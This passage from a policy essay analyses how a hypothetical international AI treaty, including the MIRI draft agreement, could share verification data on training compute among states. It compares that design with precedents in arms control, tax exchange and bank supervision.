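The five states with full access still disagreed. Russia's ambassador, whose government had the complete text, said nobody had provided evidence of continuing weapons work. He thought the whole council should judge the declaration from the inspectors' reports.

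### The MIRI draft

The clearest proposal for tiering in an AI agreement comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires supervision of runs above 10^22. State A's declared run of 1.0 × 10^26 would be 100 times the limit, but the draft's rules on information could also work in an agreement with higher limits.

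The draft creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a technical body that acts as a secretariat. Article X requires the technical body to give those two countries everything it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data, inspection results and registers, and bars it from filtering or withholding anything. Other parties can help check one another's chip stocks, but they receive information from the technical body only on particular occasions.

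| Occasion | The United States and China | Any other party |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | All data, unfiltered | No general right to the data |
| A supervised training run | Details of the run; inspectors from both countries must approve it on site | No equivalent role |
| Tests of a trained model | All results, but not the model itself | Possibly a list of the tests and a summary of the results |
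| Suspicion of another party | All data the technical body holds | An explanation from the suspected party within five days; after that, relevant information that the council considers appropriate |
| Council debates | A seat and a veto | Relevant sensitive information, if the council invites the party |
| A danger of human extinction | All data | Details, if the head of the technical body thinks that sharing them may be necessary |

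The commentary explains the privilege mainly by the need for consent. No agreement would work without both countries, they don't trust each other, and each will want to reach its verdict through its own analysis. Two independent checks also provide some redundancy. The commentary on the information rule does not argue that the data would be less safe with Norway or Brazil. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow. Security and access to AI infrastructure would attract some, and sanctions could pressure the rest.

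An advantage of the ban on filtering is that a technical body that must hand over everything can't shield China from the United States, or the United States from China. UNSCOM's staff had no such assurance, because they received only the intercepts that American agencies chose to pass on.

The ban also conflicts with another part of the same article, which requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities. If an engineer in China reported a hidden data centre, China would be entitled to the report. The draft needs an exception that puts whistleblowers' safety first.

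Enforcement raises a harder problem for the other parties. The draft permits "Protective Actions", up to military strikes on AI hardware, against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. The attacking state must publish its purpose and targets but need not publish its evidence. The other parties promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation or to retaliate. State D, a small member with no spy satellites, might therefore have to accept an attack on its neighbour because of data it had no right to see, whereas Syria refused to endorse even a finding based on such data.

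State D also couldn't tell whether the two council members were overlooking each other's breaches. The draft relies on their rivalry to prevent this, since American and Chinese analysts will each have all of the other country's data and will look hard for a breach. This seems reasonable as long as the rivalry lasts. But if the two governments privately agreed to ignore each other's larger training runs, nobody else would have the records to notice. Either could also veto a challenge inspection of its own site, because such inspections need the whole council's consent.

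Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at some sensitive data centres than at others, and they concede that the agreement might suffer if states saw this as unfair. States could well see the information rule as unfair too.

### Tax data and the ability to protect it

Tax authorities decide who may receive data based on who can keep it safe. Under a standard that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed in 2014, governments automatically send each other details of bank accounts that foreigners hold. The OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) counts 127 jurisdictions that have started these exchanges or promised to.

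To receive data, a jurisdiction must meet the conditions in the OECD's *Terms of Reference for the Confidentiality and Data Safeguards Assessment*. Its law must limit who may use the data and for what purpose. Its tax office must vet staff, restrict access by need to know, keep logs and follow recognised security standards. It must also punish misuse and tell its partners about breaches.

Reviewers examine these safeguards before a jurisdiction receives any data and again afterwards. If they find a substantive fault, the jurisdiction must correct it to start or keep receiving data, and it can get help doing so. Partners may suspend exchanges with a jurisdiction that falls short. Curaçao sent data to 78 partners in 2024 but to none in 2025, because it had suspended its exchanges while it reviewed its own safeguards.

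Some jurisdictions send data but do not receive any, many of them by choice, though it looks like second-class status. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, quotes an official explanation that 11 of them, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, have no direct taxes and don't want the data. Others don't meet the technical or legal requirements. The OECD used to list both groups together, so outsiders couldn't tell which jurisdictions had opted out and which had failed to qualify. An AI secretariat could avoid this confusion by publishing the reason in each case.

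Some poor countries have joined the standard, although critics expected it to shut them out. Another 27 jurisdictions have joined the original hundred or so, most of them developing countries without a financial centre. Rwanda and Uganda sent their first data in 2025, eight years after the earliest exchanges. Tax Research UK's *New OECD report on automatic information exchange* (2014) predicted that many poor countries would have to spend scarce resources collecting data for others before they could receive any, and this burden may have delayed some of them for a long time.

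The largest exception is for a powerful country, the United States, which exchanges data under its own law and separate agreements. In those agreements, it acknowledges that it still has to reach an equal level of exchange with its partners.

### Contribution and membership

Since 2013 the Bank for International Settlements in Basel has hosted a hub that pools confidential data on the world's largest banks. Supervisors receive reports based on the pool only if they supply data on their own banks, which gives them a reason to send good data. But a country that is home to no large international bank has no such data to supply, even if the failure of one would hurt it badly.

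The same rule in an AI agreement would exclude states without large data centres, although they too would have accepted limits on their AI work and would suffer from a breach. It might also treat some large contributors oddly. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it adhere through a special arrangement instead of becoming a party. Taiwan could then supply some of the most valuable records without a party's rights.

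Membership is a simpler criterion, because only states in the agreement see the data. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take photographs, and any member could get a copy of the pictures from any flight. After the United States left the treaty in November 2020, Russia demanded written guarantees that America's allies would not pass on pictures of Russian territory. It did not get the guarantees it wanted and left in December 2021.

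Russia may have had other motives, but its complaint was reasonable, because a country that had given up its duties could have kept the benefits through its allies. If State B left an AI agreement while its ally State C stayed in, State A would have the same worry that State C might pass State A's declarations to State B. The agreement could revoke the access of any member that passed data to an outsider, but State A would find such a transfer very hard to prove.

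Governments also differ in what they learn directly from AI companies. British and American government testers have had access to safety filters because the companies were willing to grant it, and governments without a similar arrangement had no treaty right to the same access.

### Equal rules for unequal states

Even if every member has the same right to the data, some will learn far more than others, because using the data takes computers, software and trained people. In 2025, 34 signatories of the test-ban treaty had not yet set up access, and the CTBTO acknowledges that others have access but make limited use of it.

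In 2022 the organisation started a programme to narrow this gap, which the CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes. It helps governments to open accounts and set up data centres, trains their staff, and installs equipment in the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. The European Union and Monaco have contributed money. By the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO:

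- 13 states had created or reactivated their accounts;
- 17 had established or re-established a national data centre, most recently Somalia and Latvia;
- 19 had received equipment, including Djibouti, Eswatini, the Gambia, Solomon Islands and Yemen in 2025.

These figures show who can access the data but not who uses it. The secretariat is still assessing the programme's effect by analysing how the new centres use the data and interviewing their staff. Progress is also fairly slow. At the current rate of thirteen accounts in four years, the 34 states without access would need roughly another ten years to get it.

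An AI secretariat should expect similar trouble. If a hundred sites each produced 129,600 power readings a quarter, a member entitled to all of them would receive almost 13 million numbers. State D has one official for the whole subject, and she could do very little with these. The shorter list of about a hundred numbers per site would suit her better, but at half a day per site, checking them all would still take 50 of the quarter's roughly 65 working days. Ten small states could instead share a team of five analysts if the agreement allowed one state's authorised reader to work for another.

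Differences in intelligence gathering widen the gap. State B may already have a good estimate of State A's computing from satellite pictures and intercepted messages, so the hundred numbers would add only a little to what it knows. State D would go from knowing almost nothing to being able to repeat the secretariat's calculation. An equal rule would therefore reduce State B's lead without eliminating it, while the MIRI draft would increase the lead of two countries that already have some of the best intelligence in the world.

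### Consent, equality and the number of readers

The United States and China would probably each refuse to rely on a secretariat's assurances for their security. This is a good reason to give both of them plenty of data, especially about each other. It justifies giving other members less data only if either country would refuse to sign an agreement that let forty governments read its records.

It might refuse, because wide access makes leaks likely. On the earlier assumptions, forty governments with thirteen readers each had a 41% chance of at least one leak a year. With only two such governments, it would be

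1 − 0.999^26 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6%. But a country that was checking its main rival's entire AI programme would hardly make do with thirteen people. If each of the two assigned 200 analysts, the chance would be

1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 0.33

or 33%. Leaks depend on the number of people with access, so a limit of three readers per state would protect State A better than a rule that admitted two governments and let each decide how many analysts to use. Forty states with three readers each would have 120 readers, and the chance of a leak would be about 11%.

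The argument about dangerous knowledge had some force in 2002, but it is weaker for AI because the governments with the most advanced laboratories would gain the most from State A's training code. The list of flagged anomalies is a reason to limit the number of readers, but it could help the United States or China cheat as much as any other state.

Governments that object to unequal access usually appeal to sovereign equality, the principle on which the UN Charter bases the organisation. But the Charter also gives five members a veto, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty deliberately divides its parties into two classes. States accept unequal treaties if they get enough in return. Their objection is stronger when a treaty gives them equal duties but unequal rights. Under the MIRI draft, State D would accept the same limits on training as the United States. It could leave only after twelve months'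 notice, and would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. However, it would have no general right to see whether the United States was complying.

It is unclear whether such terms would keep states out. In 2002 most of the elected members accepted the arrangement despite their annoyance, but they were not handing over their own secrets. A state that joins an AI agreement under the threat of sanctions can still submit vague declarations late. States important to the chip supply chain could also bargain for better access, because the other members need their records.

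### Four questions about a tier

A state with less access will want to know whether there is a good reason for the difference or whether other states are just powerful enough to insist on it. It helps to ask whether the criterion for access is tied to the risk in the data, whether any state can come to meet it, whether every party still gets enough information to judge compliance, and whether a state can appeal a refusal.

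| Ground for access | Tied to the risk? | Open to any state? | Enough for every party? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (Iraq's declaration) | Partly; it explains at most a quarter of the cuts | No | Doubtful; Syria said it could not judge | None beyond protest |
| A council seat (MIRI draft) | No; it reflects power and the need for consent | Only if the council admits the state | No general right to monitoring data | Only to the council |
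| Data protection (tax exchange) | Yes | Yes, at a cost and with help | No; a jurisdiction that fails receives nothing | It can correct the fault and qualify |
| Contribution (bank-data hub) | Only weakly | No; a state needs a large international bank | Not the hub's purpose | The participating supervisors decide |
| Membership (Open Skies) | Partly; members have duties that outsiders lack | Yes, if the members admit it | Yes; any member could obtain the pictures | Members could take disputes to a joint commission |

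The tax standard does best on the first two questions. It measures something that affects the risk, and a poor country can meet it with help. It does badly on the third, because a jurisdiction that fails the assessment receives nothing. In tax matters an excluded state loses some revenue, but in an AI agreement it would not know whether its neighbours were building something dangerous.

The tax standard would also not address State A's greatest fear, which is that State B will give the power log to its own engineers. State B could do so without any leak, and it would still pass any examination of its vetting, logs and passwords. An AI agreement would need another condition, perhaps that the office reading the data share no staff with the country's AI laboratories. Reviewers could check employment records, but they would have trouble finding out whether the office's staff had discussed the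 data with laboratory staff.

### State A's records under a tiered rule

An agreement could avoid the third problem by giving every member a basic set of data and requiring an assessment only for more sensitive records. The table compares this with the MIRI rule.

| State A's record | MIRI rule | Basic set plus assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The hundred or so numbers for checking the compute estimate | The United States and China | Every member |
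| Power reading for every minute | The United States and China | Assessed members with a specific doubt, if State A consents, on a terminal that the secretariat controls |
| Register of all chips | The United States and China | Same as the power readings; the secretariat compares serial numbers for everyone |
| List of flagged anomalies | The United States and China | State A sees its own when the secretariat asks for an explanation; other members learn of those it can't explain |
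| Whistleblower's report | The United States and China, unless the clause on identities prevails | No government |
| Training code | American and Chinese inspectors read it at the site | Inspectors read it at the site |

The terminal removes only part of the danger from State B, because State B could still run its calculation there without taking the log home. Supervising the room or checking outputs does more to prevent this misuse than any certificate of good security.

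Requiring State A's consent could bring back discrimination, however. State A might show the power log to an ally and refuse State B, although both had passed the assessment and had the same doubt. The agreement could require State A to show the log to both or neither. But State A might then show it to nobody, leaving the other states to rely on the hundred numbers and whatever explanation State A gave the council.

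If the United States and China insisted on seeing more, they could exchange fuller data about each other. Each would reveal as much as it learned, and everyone else's records would stay under the common rule. This would meet most of the need for assurance that Scher and colleagues describe. It would not satisfy either country's wish to watch third states closely, but both can use their intelligence services to do so.

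Suppose State D fails its assessment because its office keeps no access log. The secretariat should give State D written reasons, lend it suitable software and reassess it within, say, six months. If State D thinks the reviewers were wrong, a panel with no members from State A or State D could hear its appeal. Meanwhile, if State D still doubts that State A's chips ran at 40% of their top speed, it could ask the outside auditor, who would read the power log and report her own figure with a margin of error.
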